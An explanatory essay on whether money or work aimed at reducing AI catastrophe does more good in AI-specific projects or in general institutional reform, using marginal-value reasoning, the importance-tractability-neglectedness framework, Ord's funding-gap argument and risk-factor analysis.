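# AI-specific work or general institutional improvement: where an extra dollar or year of work reduces AI risk most

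## The choice, and the three factors used to compare the options

People who want to lower the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) can work on AI itself or on the institutions that will have to deal with it: elections, ministries, and the habits and tools a society uses to find out what is true. They worry about different catastrophes. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, lists the loss of human control over autonomous systems and the use of AI by dictators or other groups to concentrate power as leading dangers in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. It also lists misuse, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help. 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort help most. Much of the vocabulary of this debate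 comes from that movement.

A donor might have $1 million to give this year and two applicants for it. One tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The other campaigns to change how a country votes, on the theory that a better-chosen legislature would govern better, including on AI. For this decision, the donor cares only about how much the gift lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, so any other benefits of voting reform, such as fairer taxes or better schools, don't count.

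### What each kind of work includes

AI-specific work is research, policy or advocacy whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. General institutional improvement is work to make democracy, government competence or public reasoning better across all problems. Two terms of art recur in descriptions of it. State capacity is a government's ability to decide on a policy and carry it out, and epistemics is how well people and institutions form accurate beliefs. Both kinds of work turn up in all three areas:

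| Area | AI-specific work | General institutional improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Research on how to stop a small group from seizing power with AI; legislative oversight of military AI | Replacing first-past-the-post voting; protecting voting systems against tampering |
| State capacity | A government body that tests AI models; hiring AI engineers into a regulator | Faster procedures for emergencies; better recruitment across the civil service |
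| Epistemics | Forecasts of AI progress; regular surveys of AI experts | Prediction markets; training officials to judge probabilities |

Several of the general examples come from 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*. First-past-the-post voting gives the seat to the candidate with the most votes, even if most voters chose someone else. The interest in emergency procedures comes partly from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans waited far longer for reliable rapid tests than people in similar countries. Prediction markets let people bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a shared estimate of the event's probability.

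The columns overlap. A government office that tests AI models has a purpose specific to AI and is also part of state capacity. AI-focused institutional work, which means building or reforming institutions so that they handle AI well, is a third position between the other two. 80,000 Hours similarly says that corporate governance rules that help developers of risky technology cooperate improve decision making, and may also be among the most direct ways to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

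### The value of the next dollar

The donor's decision depends on marginal value, the good that the $1 million does when added to what others already spend, so the donor does not have to decide whether AI or democracy matters more. GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator, explains the idea with an invented example. A charity can spend $1 million on bed nets in the areas with the most malaria and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each, then spend another $2 million in areas with less malaria and save 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average across the whole programme is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million has come in pays $8,000 for each life saved.

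A field can also be important even if another donation to it would do little good. Good government affects war, epidemics and incomes, but we can't infer from this how much one more campaign would add to the efforts of parties, foundations and states. Likewise, even though AI risk is grave, one more testing group might not find anything the existing groups miss.

Funding is not closely proportional to a problem's importance. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives roughly 100 times as much research funding, according to *Strategic Cause Selection*, a statement of method by Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy. That is about twelve times as much research money per death. A donor might therefore suspect that the next dollar would do more against tuberculosis, but would still need to know how easily research can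 make progress on each disease.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits marginal value into three factors, building on a scheme from Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours calls the first two scale and solvability; the commoner names are importance and tractability. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the scheme, writes the definitions out as fractions:

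- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar (or extra person)

Multiplied together, they give:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

Multiplying the three fractions cancels "% solved", which is the denominator of the first and the numerator of the second, and "% increase in resources", which is the denominator of the second and the numerator of the third. The result is the marginal value the donor wanted to know.

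Take two problems with invented figures, one small with little money behind it and one large with a great deal:

| | Small problem | Large problem |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving all of it | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
| Importance: good done per 1% solved | 10 units | 100 units |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more resources | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Yearly spending now | $100 million | $10 billion |
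| Neglectedness: % increase from an extra $1 million | 1 | 0.01 |
| Good done by the extra $1 million | 1 unit | 0.1 unit |

The large problem is ten times as important, but the extra $1 million does ten times as much good on the small one because the large problem already receives a hundred times as much spending. The ranking also depends on tractability, the middle factor. If a 1% increase in resources solved 1% of the large problem instead of 0.1%, the extra $1 million would do equal good on either problem. 80,000 Hours finds tractability the hardest factor to score because it requires a prediction, while the other two mostly require measurement.

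80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, and adds the scores instead of multiplying. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by at least four points, a factor of 100, and treats a difference of three or less as a close call. The tenfold gap in the donor example above is two points, so it is a close call by this standard. Someone giving a year of work instead of money would add a fourth score for personal fit, which runs from zero to four points. An exceptional campaigner who would make a poor AI researcher could reasonably choose on the basis of fit.

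Neglectedness is one of the three factors because the first people to work on a problem tend to take the easiest opportunities. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* compares them to fruit pickers who clear the low branches before fetching a ladder. Critics doubt that returns always fall as more people join, and 80,000 Hours grants that they may sometimes rise.

Some scoring conventions affect the donor's two applicants differently. A campaign to change a voting system mostly wins or loses outright, while a testing group may make progress model by model. 80,000 Hours compares both by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem scores the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. It also usually counts only "direct effort", meaning work by people deliberately trying to solve the problem. Work that helps by accident, such as a company making its models more reliable because customers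 want that, affects the tractability score instead. If that work has already used up the promising approaches, extra direct effort will achieve less.

How broadly the donor defines each problem also affects the comparison. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to come out ahead of broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. Comparing "dangerous abilities in AI models" with "bad government" therefore biases the result toward AI work. A comparison with "the voting system of one country" would be fairer. Even then, the donor must estimate how much of the reform's benefit reaches AI risk (its carry-over), and people disagree about how to do that.

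### What "broad" means

Writers on this subject often call AI-specific work targeted or narrow, and general institutional work broad. The philosopher Nick Beckstead developed the distinction in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He placed better education for talented young people at the broad end of a spectrum, stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth at the targeted end, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere between. Broad attempts rely on unforeseeable ripple effects, while targeted attempts aim at more specific results.

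Other versions soon followed. In a talk that July, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead contrasted work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's capacity to meet a broad range of them. 80,000 Hours' *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017) puts the contrast in terms of scenarios: some changes matter a great deal in a narrow range of them, and others are useful in many. These are not quite the same idea. Robert Wiblin (2015), in *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?*, suspected that people were talking past each other and listed six things they might mean:

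- whether the path from the work to its effect is long or short
- whether there are many such paths or few
- whether the path works in many possible futures or only in one
- whether it has many weak steps, which may well fail, or few
- whether a weak step comes early or late
- whether the plan starts with few routes and opens into many, or starts with many and narrows to few

The donor's applicants compare differently depending on which of these factors is used. The testing group's path to reducing risk is fairly short. The group finds a dangerous ability, the developer or a regulator acts on the finding, and the model is released with better safeguards or not at all. The group has few other ways to reduce risk, and this one works only in futures where tests can reveal the danger in time. The voting campaign's path is longer, because the campaign has to win, the new system has to produce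 a different legislature, and that legislature has to make better decisions about AI. But the last step could happen in many ways (a wiser law, a more competent regulator, a treaty) and in many futures, including some in which the main danger from AI is one nobody has thought of yet.

Replying to Wiblin in *Comment on 'What is a 'broad intervention'*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed separate words for two of these dimensions. "Direct" and "indirect" describe short and long paths, while "broad" and "narrow" describe many paths and few. Cotton-Barratt worries most about work that is both indirect and narrow, because one mistake anywhere in a single long chain can undo the whole effect. For example, a chain of five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With three such independent chains, the chance that at least one succeeds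 is about 70%.

Independence is a demanding condition, however, and the voting campaign does not meet it, because every later path closes if the campaign loses. Wiblin describes lobbying over education policy similarly, with many paths that all depend on first changing the law. Having many paths also doesn't help if they all pass through something harmful. Wiblin gives the example of a plan with many routes to better forecasting, in a world where better forecasting turns out to do damage.

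The distinction also affects how much evidence a donor should ask for. It is usually easier to find out whether direct and narrow work succeeds, so Cotton-Barratt would hold it to a higher standard of proof. On that view, the testing group should give the donor better evidence than the campaign does, because it can get that evidence more easily.

### Leverage

Supporters of either applicant may say the gift has leverage, meaning that a small effort redirects a larger amount of other people's money, labour or power. A finding from the testing group could lead a company to spend many times $1 million on safeguards. A successful voting campaign could change who controls a national budget.

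Leverage is how much of other people's resources a gift moves. It is easy to confuse with neglectedness, which depends on how much others were already spending on the problem. Coefficient Giving reports that donors with expertise often find leverage points in areas that already receive substantial attention. The three-factor formula has no separate term for leverage. If the donor counts only direct effort as resources, redirected money raises tractability, because a given increase in effort then solves more of the problem.

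The amount of money moved is a poor measure of the good done, since the money would otherwise have gone to something else. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives an imaginary case in which a charity buys $5,000 of pills, which causes a government to spend $5,000 handing them out, and together they save 1,000 lives. Without the pills, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. The charity's $5,000 therefore saves 750 extra lives at a cost of about $6.67 each, compared with $5 each if we ignore what the government gave up.

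Gifts can also displace other money. If another funder would have paid for the pills, the charity has freed that funder's money for some other use, which GiveWell calls "funging", from "fungibility". When GiveWell adjusted its estimates for both effects, the Against Malaria Foundation's value fell to 0.8 times what it had been under the older method, which counted everyone's costs equally. The value of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity that relies on donated drugs and government staff, doubled. These adjustments are modest compared with the ratios that fundraisers like to quote. GiveWell (2011) had already advised suspicion of the largest ratios, because a donor whose $1 appears to bring in $9 from someone else is quite likely to be the one whose money is being steered.

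## The case for AI-specific work

Supporters of AI-specific work argue that it receives little money, that AI has become urgent, that donors can check the results soon, and that a few specialists can have a lot of influence while rules and company practices are still forming. A donor can reject one of these arguments and still accept the others.

### The funding gap

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known argument from funding in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He says that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. According to *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord concludes that people who reasonably disagree about the merits of the two should still favour targeted work. He adds that targeted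 work can achieve more now than in past centuries because most of the risk comes from technologies developed since about 1950.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't require donors to settle how much voting reform or a better civil service would help with AI. Two donors should make the same choice even if one thinks broad work is ten times as effective as AI-specific work and the other thinks it is half as effective, provided the funding gap is much larger than their disagreement.

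We can use the three-factor formula to work out what would overturn Ord's conclusion. If broad spending is 20,000 times targeted spending, the percentage increase from an extra $1 million is 20,000 times as large for targeted work as for broad work. Broad work then does more per dollar only if a 1% increase in its funding lowers the risk more than 20,000 times as much as a 1% increase in targeted funding. With invented totals of $2 trillion for broad work and $100 million for targeted work, those increases are $20 billion and $1 million. If $20 billion for schools, courts and diplomacy lowered the risk 500 times as much as $1 million for targeted work, targeted work would still do 40 times as much per dollar.

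Whether 20,000 is an absurd advantage to ask for depends on how quickly returns fall as a field grows. Suppose the value of the next dollar in a field is q / Sᵃ, where S is what the field already receives, q is how effective its work is at a given level of spending, and a is the speed at which returns fall. Broad work then wins if its q is more than 20,000ᵃ times that of targeted work:

| a | Fall in the next dollar's value when spending doubles | Advantage broad work needs at equal spending |
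|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20,000 times |
| 0.5 | 29% | 141 times |
| 0.25 | 16% | 12 times |
| 0 | none | any advantage at all |

If doubling a field's funding halves the value of the next dollar, almost every donor should favour AI-specific work because of the funding gap. If doubling reduces that value by only 16%, a donor who thinks broad work is twelve times as effective should be indifferent, and reasonable people do disagree by that much. Ord's conclusion therefore depends on two empirical premises, the size of the gap and how quickly returns fall, and on a judgement about how much reasonable estimates of effectiveness can differ.

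The ratio describes whole categories of work, but donors fund particular projects. Much broad spending goes to things like schools, which states would pay for regardless of existential risk. The gap shrinks a great deal if we count only people deliberately trying to improve how institutions make decisions. 80,000 Hours guesses that 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the kinds of decision-making reform it finds most exciting. It puts the number working on AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to act as intended, and limiting the damage when they don't) at about 1,000. On those figures, a well-chosen institutional project could be as neglected as AI safety.

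In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord accepts that conditions such as peace between great powers affect the total risk, but fears that this will draw people who choose less carefully into "generic work on things that everyone regards as important anyway". If almost everything affects such a condition, one person's contribution to it is small. Ord also multiplies the three factors by the quality of the particular opportunity, and thinks some opportunities are a hundred times better than others. An outstanding reform project could therefore make up for a hundredfold disadvantage in its field, but not a 20,000-fold one.

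Ord's ratio covers targeted work on every existential risk, including asteroids, so the argument needs another step to reach AI. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, quotes the rule Ord uses. If risks are equally tractable, or if we can't tell which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to their share of the total risk. A donor should then give where the world falls furthest short of that division. Ord counts AI and engineered pandemics among the biggest risks, so on this rule they should get the largest shares.

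Sarah Weiler and three co-authors object in *A Critique of The Precipice* (2022) that Ord hardly tries to estimate tractability and doesn't justify the rule. They suspect that AI alignment is harder to make progress on than biological risk, because nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. If they are right, low tractability could cancel part of AI work's advantage from neglectedness. Some funders agree that neglectedness isn't enough. Cari Tuna, who with Dustin Moskovitz provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that a problem can be neglected because it is hard to make progress on.

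AI-specific work has also become less neglected since Ord wrote. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026, about a sixfold rise in two years. If all targeted work had grown sixfold while broad spending stood still, a 20,000-to-1 ratio of broad to targeted spending would have fallen to about 3,300 to 1. This would weaken Ord's argument without reversing it, and Coefficient Giving still considers efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded" (*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*).

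### Urgency and bottlenecks

80,000 Hours has an argument for direct work that doesn't depend on funding ratios. It thinks direct work usually does more for a particular problem because it can target whatever is holding up progress. In its example, someone who believes that climate policy fails because people care too little about the future could study how to overcome that bias. But even a technique that worked would reduce emissions only if the right institutions adopted it and applied it to climate decisions. A think-tank researcher who looks for the most effective ways to cut emissions doesn't depend on those steps.

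The argument holds only if one problem is significantly more urgent than the others and the person has an opportunity to work on it directly. The donor with $1 million meets the first condition by assumption, since only AI risk counts for this decision. For everyone else, the first condition depends on how the world's problems compare. 80,000 Hours currently ranks loss of control of advanced AI first, AI-enabled concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third, but describes them as nearly tied.

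The ranking depends partly on the size of the possible loss. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was about 5%. Roughly 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation.

Timing is another reason to favor AI-specific work. Since 2020, the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus for how long AI will take to match the generality of human abilities has fallen from 50 years to five. 80,000 Hours thinks most work on AI risk is likely to be more useful before AI becomes transformative, so it gives less weight to anything whose benefits arrive late. Emily Oehlsen, president of the funder Coefficient Giving, gives the same reason for its rapid growth in this area: "transformative AI may arrive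 soon, and the world isn’t ready for it".

These premises are empirical, although the estimates of catastrophe are much harder to test than the forecasts of progress. Forecasters can compare a prediction about AI abilities with what happens a few years later, but they can't check an estimate of a 5% chance of extinction that way.

Institutions are sometimes the bottleneck, and 80,000 Hours grants that better decision making may be a necessary step if nobody can implement a solution without it. For example, if the testing group reports a dangerous ability to a regulator and nobody on the regulator's staff can understand the report, the regulator needs to hire someone who can, and another test adds little. The donor can check for this problem by asking what happened to the group's earlier findings.

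Solving one part of AI risk can also leave another unsolved. 80,000 Hours points out that even if researchers made AI systems perfectly obedient, a small group could use them to seize power, for example by replacing soldiers who might refuse orders. It estimates that only tens of people work directly on that danger, compared with about 1,000 on alignment and control. The main obstacle there may be political, such as a legislature's lack of power to find out whom the military's AI systems obey. So even a donor who focuses on AI-specific work won't always have reason to prefer technical research.

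People who favour focus also say that general work spreads effort too thinly, which is true of some resources but not others. If a think tank's staff spend a month on pensions, they have a month less for AI policy. But a pensions ministry and an AI regulator can both use a better way to recruit civil servants. Breadth is still a disadvantage for a donor who cares only about AI if campaigners have to win over dozens of ministries that will never deal with it.

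Another reason 80,000 Hours is less confident about institutional decision making than about AI is that the people it consulted disagree a lot about which reforms are best. It sees AI as a better-defined problem, but it also reports radical disagreements over what to do about AI, so this difference shouldn't count for much.

### Results that are easier to check

A donor who can tell whether a project works can stop funding it when it doesn't. Suppose one project in five works, and it takes a year to find out which. A donor could split the first year's money equally among the five, then give everything to the one that worked. From the second year on, each dollar would achieve five times as much, as long as that project could use the extra money equally well. If it took fifteen years to find out, most of the money would have gone to the four failures.

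This is the benefit of short causal chains. But Cotton-Barratt sets a higher standard of proof for such work. By that standard, a testing group that has produced no evidence in three years should lose more of the donor's confidence than a voting campaign that also has none.

Within a year or two, the testing group can show a donor whether it gained access to models, whether it found dangerous abilities, and whether a developer changed a release because of them. It can't show that a catastrophe would otherwise have happened. 80,000 Hours admits that it is much harder to know whether one is making progress on AI risk than on global health, pandemics or factory farming. The voting campaign also gets one very clear result, because it wins or loses on a known date. The testing group's advantage is in the steps that follow an early result, because the donor can see a company respond to a test sooner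 than a new voting system can produce a legislature and that legislature can pass an AI law.

The length of a chain also depends partly on how we describe it. In *What is a ‘broad intervention’ and what is a ‘narrow intervention’?*, Wiblin suggests counting something as a step only if it is less than 99% likely to happen, and concedes that even this leaves room for arbitrary choices. "The developer acts on the finding" could be one step or four: the safety team believes the result, the executives agree to a delay, the engineers find a fix, and no rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Wiblin also expects most chains that matter to the long-term future to be very long by normal standards.

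Funders of AI work often rely on early signs of promise because results come later. Tuna told Stanford PACS that, for riskier grants, Coefficient Giving looks for a credible account of how the work would succeed, people with the right expertise, and the possibility of incremental progress towards a distant goal. EA Funds, which is starting a fund for early-stage AI projects, expects most of its grants to yield modest returns or none, with the occasional great success making up for the rest. If returns are that uneven, a donor can learn little from one disappointing project about whether the strategy is good. The donor would need to see many grants, or rely on the judgement of someone who has.

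Where the future is hard to predict, Ord advises putting knowledge and capacity building ahead of direct work, according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*. So he doesn't always recommend the work with the shortest chain of steps to lower risk. Training AI safety researchers, for example, is AI-specific capacity building, and its effect on risk depends on what those researchers later decide to do.

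### Influence while the rules are new

Supporters of AI-specific work also argue that a few specialists can now affect decisions that will be much harder to change later. A company writing its first safety procedures can easily adopt a good testing method, but switching to one will be harder once it has built products and schedules around a worse method. The same applies to a new regulator's budget and powers. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, include liability laws, certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. People who help draft such rules early may be able to settle details that later officials inherit.

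Supporters can point to individual careers. 80,000 Hours advised Neel Nanda, then a mathematics undergraduate who expected to go into finance or take a master's degree, and introduced Nanda to AI safety researchers. Nanda now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work from the inside. Many others whom 80,000 Hours advised before 2020 also lead teams working on AI risk. These careers show that early entrants can reach influential positions in a young field, but not how much their work has lowered the risk.

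Animal welfare offers better evidence that a targeted campaign can change company practice. 80,000 Hours describes a campaign that spent about $85 million over ten years persuading hundreds of companies in the United States and the European Union to stop using eggs from caged hens. It credits the switch with sparing around a billion birds from cages, or about 12 birds per dollar. But the change added only one to three cents to the cost of an egg. An AI developer that delays a powerful model may lose its lead to a rival, so we should expect more resistance.

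The largest current claim of leverage is about grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The lower figure is believable, since Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on those teams, and $1 billion divided among them is about $23 million each. Coefficient Giving is trying to hire, so it has an obvious reason to quote the higher figure. Much of the money a new grantmaker moves would go to AI safety anyway, so their contribution is to find better projects or fund them sooner.

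Leverage also multiplies mistakes. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether working on cutting-edge models to understand and align them raises or lowers overall risk. If it raises risk, a specialist who persuades a company to do more of it does more harm than one the company ignores. To test the claim of leverage, researchers would therefore have to find out what companies and governments would have done without the specialists, and whether the specialists' influence was an improvement.

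If grantmakers really are the bottleneck, an extra $1 million might go unspent until a good project appears, while an extra year from someone who can start or assess projects would put other people's money to use. The recruitment post describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, and only a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects for them. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving still sees a role for new donors, who can support organisations that its largest funder is not well placed to support. The donor with $1 million should therefore ask the testing group which large funders have already turned it down, and why.

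## The case for general institutional improvement

A donor who funds the testing group is betting that somebody already knows roughly how AI could cause a catastrophe, and therefore what to test for. People who prefer general institutional improvement think such bets have a poor record. They would rather make governments and the public better at handling problems of any kind, including AI dangers that nobody has described yet.

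### The argument from history

In 2013 and 2014, three writers independently made this argument, each with a story about someone in the past who wanted to help the future. In Beckstead's story, reproduced in the EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions, a person in 1500 reads a novel that includes a telephone and decides to help future people talk over long distances. This person knows far too little to produce a useful design, and would help more by becoming a teacher or resisting political and religious threats to science.

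Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows nothing of game theory, computation theory or most of modern economics. This person would almost certainly fail to pick the specific issue that would matter most centuries later, but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and institutions that help people cooperate would still be valuable. Branwen (2014), in *Optimal existential risk reduction investment*, describes someone in England in 1500 who tries to prevent the end of the world by spending a lifetime researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. The same person could instead have worked, invested or made scientific discoveries, and so added a little to the growth that later paid for vaccines and space programmes.

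All three think targeted work would have failed, but they disagree about what should have replaced it. Branwen favours economic growth and technology. Tomasik deliberately leaves both off a list of robustly good things, because faster technology may do harm. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) presents an economic model in which risk rises as a society invents dangerous technologies, then falls once it is rich enough to spend heavily on safety, so growth could increase risk before reducing it. The right broad cause is also easier to pick in hindsight. A thoughtful person in 1500 might well have given to the Church, considering it the surest guardian of wisdom.

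Telephones also had no deadline, so Beckstead's reader could leave the work to later generations, who would want telephones too and would be far better at making them. With AI, the better-informed people have to arrive before the catastrophe. Tomasik's doubts are about guesses more than a few decades ahead, whereas some forecasters expect general AI within about five years. Tomasik also concedes that a target offers high leverage if it is guessed well.

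Forecasts made only a few years before a technology arrives can be wrong too. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72*, the interview in which Ord warned against generic work, mention that Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and was overseeing the first reactor within four years. Wilbur Wright thought heavier-than-air flight was at least fifty years away, two years before inventing it. But both men expected the technology too late, and if experts tend to err in that direction, targeted work should start sooner.

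Ord's reply to the historical argument is that the risks have changed. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the danger people pose to themselves rose above the risk from natural causes only with the atomic bomb. That natural risk must be low, because humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If it had been even a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. So Branwen's Englishman had hardly any extinction risk to reduce, and no means of reducing it. People working on AI today face a much larger risk and can examine the technology that causes it.

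Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with AI contributing one in ten and engineered pandemics one in thirty. Simply added together, AI and engineered pandemics make up four-fifths of the total, and people can target both. But Ord also says that people discovered many of the known risks only in the past hundred years, and he sees no particular sign that we are running out of new ones. According to Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, Ord ranks a still unknown risk as the second or third largest (Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*). Ord's reply doesn't help with that part of the danger, because people can't target a risk they haven't identified.

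Our donor cares only about AI, so we can set aside unknown technologies, but AI may still do harm in unknown ways. Even the known ways differ a great deal. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord on the possibility of a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people hand over a growing share of power to AI systems. The testing group could examine every model for dangerous abilities and miss this, because no single model would have to do anything alarming. A legislature that kept track of who was really making the government's decisions would have a better chance of noticing.

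### Risk factors

Ord prefers targeted work, but he also thinks weak institutions are a large part of the problem. In *The Precipice* (2020) he writes that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes it could never recover from. At a Nuclear Threat Initiative seminar, he said that "either we destroy ourselves or we build institutions to manage it", and suggested starting with 1% of global GDP.

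Ord measures how much such conditions matter by treating them as risk factors, which raise the chance of catastrophe without necessarily being catastrophes themselves. War between great powers is one example. The size of a risk factor is how much the total risk over the coming century would fall if the factor were absent and everything else stayed the same. Ord guesses that ruling out great-power war would remove about a tenth of the total. Since he puts the total at one in six, that is about 1.7 percentage points, far more than the risk from asteroids. Countries that didn't expect to fight each other would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, which would reduce several risks at once.

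One factor can also act on several risks by weakening the governments that have to deal with all of them. Ord suggests that the strain of climate change on governments might raise the largest risks by about a tenth. Applied to his own estimates, that would give:

| Risk this century | Ord's estimate | Without the strain | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 9.09% | 0.91 |
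| Engineered pandemics | 3.33% | 3.03% | 0.30 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.001 |

The total reduction is about 1.2 percentage points, slightly above the range of 0.1 to 1 that Ord guesses for climate change as a whole. He stresses that these numbers are very rough. Three-quarters of the reduction comes from AI, because AI is the largest risk in the table. So a donor who counts only AI risk still gets most of the benefit, provided the factor affects AI risk as strongly as it affects the other risks.

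Arguments from risk factors can go wrong when they depend on two rare disasters happening together. If each has a one-in-a-hundred chance and they are independent, the chance of both is one in ten thousand. Ord therefore finds it hard to see how such "double catastrophes" could add much to total risk. A common condition that makes a large risk slightly worse matters more, and poor government is a plausible example.

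The contributions of different factors also overlap. Suppose AI risk is 10%, and that either lasting peace or competent regulators would halve it. Either alone would remove five percentage points, but both together would remove only 7.5, because the second halves the risk that remains after the first. If three factors would each halve a risk on their own, their shares add up to 150%. Donors who add up the claims of several institutional charities will therefore overestimate what the charities can achieve together.

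Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to separating risks from risk factors. They argue that researchers treat AI as a direct risk, although the account of how it would kill everyone is far from complete and some of the possible paths are quite indirect. They would ask how much any process raises the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world it acts on. Ord's comparison already allows this, since we can imagine the absence of a risk as easily as the absence of a risk factor. Cremer and Kemp's objection applies better to how people use the categories, for example when someone working on asteroids seems to be tackling the real issue and a diplomat easing tension between China and the United States doesn't.

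None of this shows how much the donor's money would reduce AI risk. Ord's figure for great-power war is the value of eliminating it, and $1 million buys at most a tiny reduction in its likelihood. To compare the voting campaign with the testing group, the donor would need to know how much of AI risk comes from bad government and how much the reform would improve government.

### People who don't know which events will be decisive

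Todd's classification of longtermists helps explain why informed people still disagree. Longtermists believe our actions matter most for their effects on the very distant future, over thousands or even millions of years. They look for moments when a decision could change the course of that future. Todd sorts longtermists by when they expect such moments and whether they think they can identify them in advance.

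| Position | Belief about the decisive moments | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The present isn't special, or later people will be better placed to act | Building a movement, research into priorities, saving money |
| Urgent and broad | Some will come in the next few decades, but we don't know which | Reducing risk factors; skills that are useful in many fields |
| Urgent and targeted at existential risk | They will come soon, and we know the main dangers | Work on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons |
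| Urgent and targeted at other lasting changes | They will come soon, and we know what could shape the future short of catastrophe | Mostly influencing which values AI development locks in |

Someone in the second group expects a crisis but can't say whether it will begin with a laboratory accident, a coup or a war over chips. Preparing for only one of them would probably waste the money. Better relations between great powers would help with all of them, because countries can prevent many catastrophes only by acting together.

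Deciding that AI is the danger doesn't necessarily put the donor in the third group, because someone can be sure that AI will be decisive and still be quite unsure which event in its development will be. The testing group is well placed if the important moment is a company's decision to release a model, but the state of the legislature and the courts may matter more if it is a president's decision to put AI in charge of the army.

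People in Todd's second group, who take the urgent and broad position, also want results soon, which counts against some general reforms. A new voting system that takes twenty years to produce better laws would do little to help with a crisis expected in ten. It would suit a patient donor better, although patient longtermists would usually rather invest in people who will recognise the decisive moment when it comes. People in the second group therefore have reason to favour general improvements that work quickly, such as emergency procedures and communication channels between rival governments.

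Todd gives the broad position only a little credence, but in 2020 he thought broad work was underfunded. He said many longtermists would consider it reasonable to put 10% of their resources into such work, but the effective altruism community seemed to be spending much less than a couple of percent on it. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, pointed out that many people outside the community already work on things like preventing conflict, and Todd accepted that reducing great-power conflict is "not as especially neglected". The community's low spending is a reason to give only if other people's spending hasn't already filled the gap.

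Other supporters of broad work don't want it to replace targeted work. Wiblin (2016), in *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects*, includes both targeted risk reduction and the promotion of peace and wisdom among the most promising options. Tomasik thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, was doing some of the best work available. Tomasik had once been unimpressed by its research because it resembled what good academic philosophers and scientists were already doing, but later concluded that the academics' work was more valuable than it had seemed, and that the institute's work was not astronomically more valuable than theirs.

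### Findings that nobody acts on

Safety research reduces risk only if someone with power uses it. Before the first nuclear test, scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the explosion might start a reaction that would burn off the oceans. They thought this unlikely, but many worried that their calculations had missed something. As far as Wiblin and colleagues know, nobody told the US President, who had the authority to stop the test.

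Even when a warning arrives, the response can fail. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British research facility, and investigators traced the leak to a badly maintained pipe. The authorities renewed the facility's licence after repairs, and two weeks later there was another leak.

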